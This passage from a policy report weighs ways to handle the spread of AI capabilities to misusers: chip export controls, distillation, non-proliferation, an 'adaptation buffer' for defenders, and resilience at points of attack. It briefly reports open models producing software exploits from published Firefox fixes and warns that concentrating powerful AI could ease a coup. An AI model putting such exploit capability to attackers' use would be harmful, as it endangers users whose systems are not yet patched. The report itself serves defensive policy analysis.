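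Chip controls slow the access effect by making it harder to train and run large models. They have little direct effect on small groups, which can rent a few chips or use somebody else's service. They affect these groups mainly by leaving Chinese companies with fewer chips, and so perhaps with weaker models to give away. Distillation weakens the controls by passing on some of what American developers learned with their own chips. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what the controls were for, which makes it hard to say whether they are working.

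The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be partly enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are a similar physical bottleneck for training a model, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

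Non-proliferation would also need China's help, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, explores whether the two governments could cooperate to prevent non-state actors from misusing AI. They share an interest in this, but the dispute over distillation will probably make cooperation harder. Non-proliferation might also make a coup more likely, because the fewer people who have powerful AI, the easier it is for one of them to gain exclusive use of it.

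### Using the delay

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that preparing for AI capabilities to spread is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop them from spreading. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". When a leading model first learns to find a new kind of software flaw, for instance, defenders could use it to fix their systems before attackers have anything comparable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who has AI blocks beneficial uses and gets harder as more companies develop it, so societies should also learn to avoid, withstand and repair the damage AI can cause.

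The buffer may be too short. The House committees cite an American developer's report that by September 2026 an open model from Z.ai could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. Companies can install some updates in that time, but replacing old equipment or getting a new vaccine authorised usually takes longer. There can be no buffer at all even when programmers have already fixed a flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

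Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same methods could stop millions of other attacks. Another specialist, Papadatos, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and to lengthen their head start where possible. Chip controls and better protection against distillation could both lengthen it without anyone having to keep a capability secret forever.

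### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction. They expect AI to change society gradually, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They would put most defences where attacks happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email does not have the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can check the link, the sender's history and the number of recipients. These defences work regardless of who built the model or whether its weights are public.

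Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction is brittle. If safety depends on keeping dangerous models within a few companies, a single leak can defeat it, and until then those companies hold great power with little competition. Resilience spreads both the work and the control among many organisations.

Their approach is weakest where attackers have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse model. Society can learn from a wave of fraudulent emails, but a single engineered pathogen could do catastrophic harm before society adapts. The speed of hacking tools in 2026 is another reason not to rely on slow adoption, since criminals can try new software without institutional approval.

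Governments can set different policies for different uses of AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest generally using the leading models for defence, while preparing early to restrict the few capabilities that heavily favour attackers. Under this approach, a government could allow open models to write emails and computer code but limit access to the models best at designing biological viruses. Deciding which models to restrict would be hard, because a general model that is good at medicine will usually contain a great deal of information about disease.
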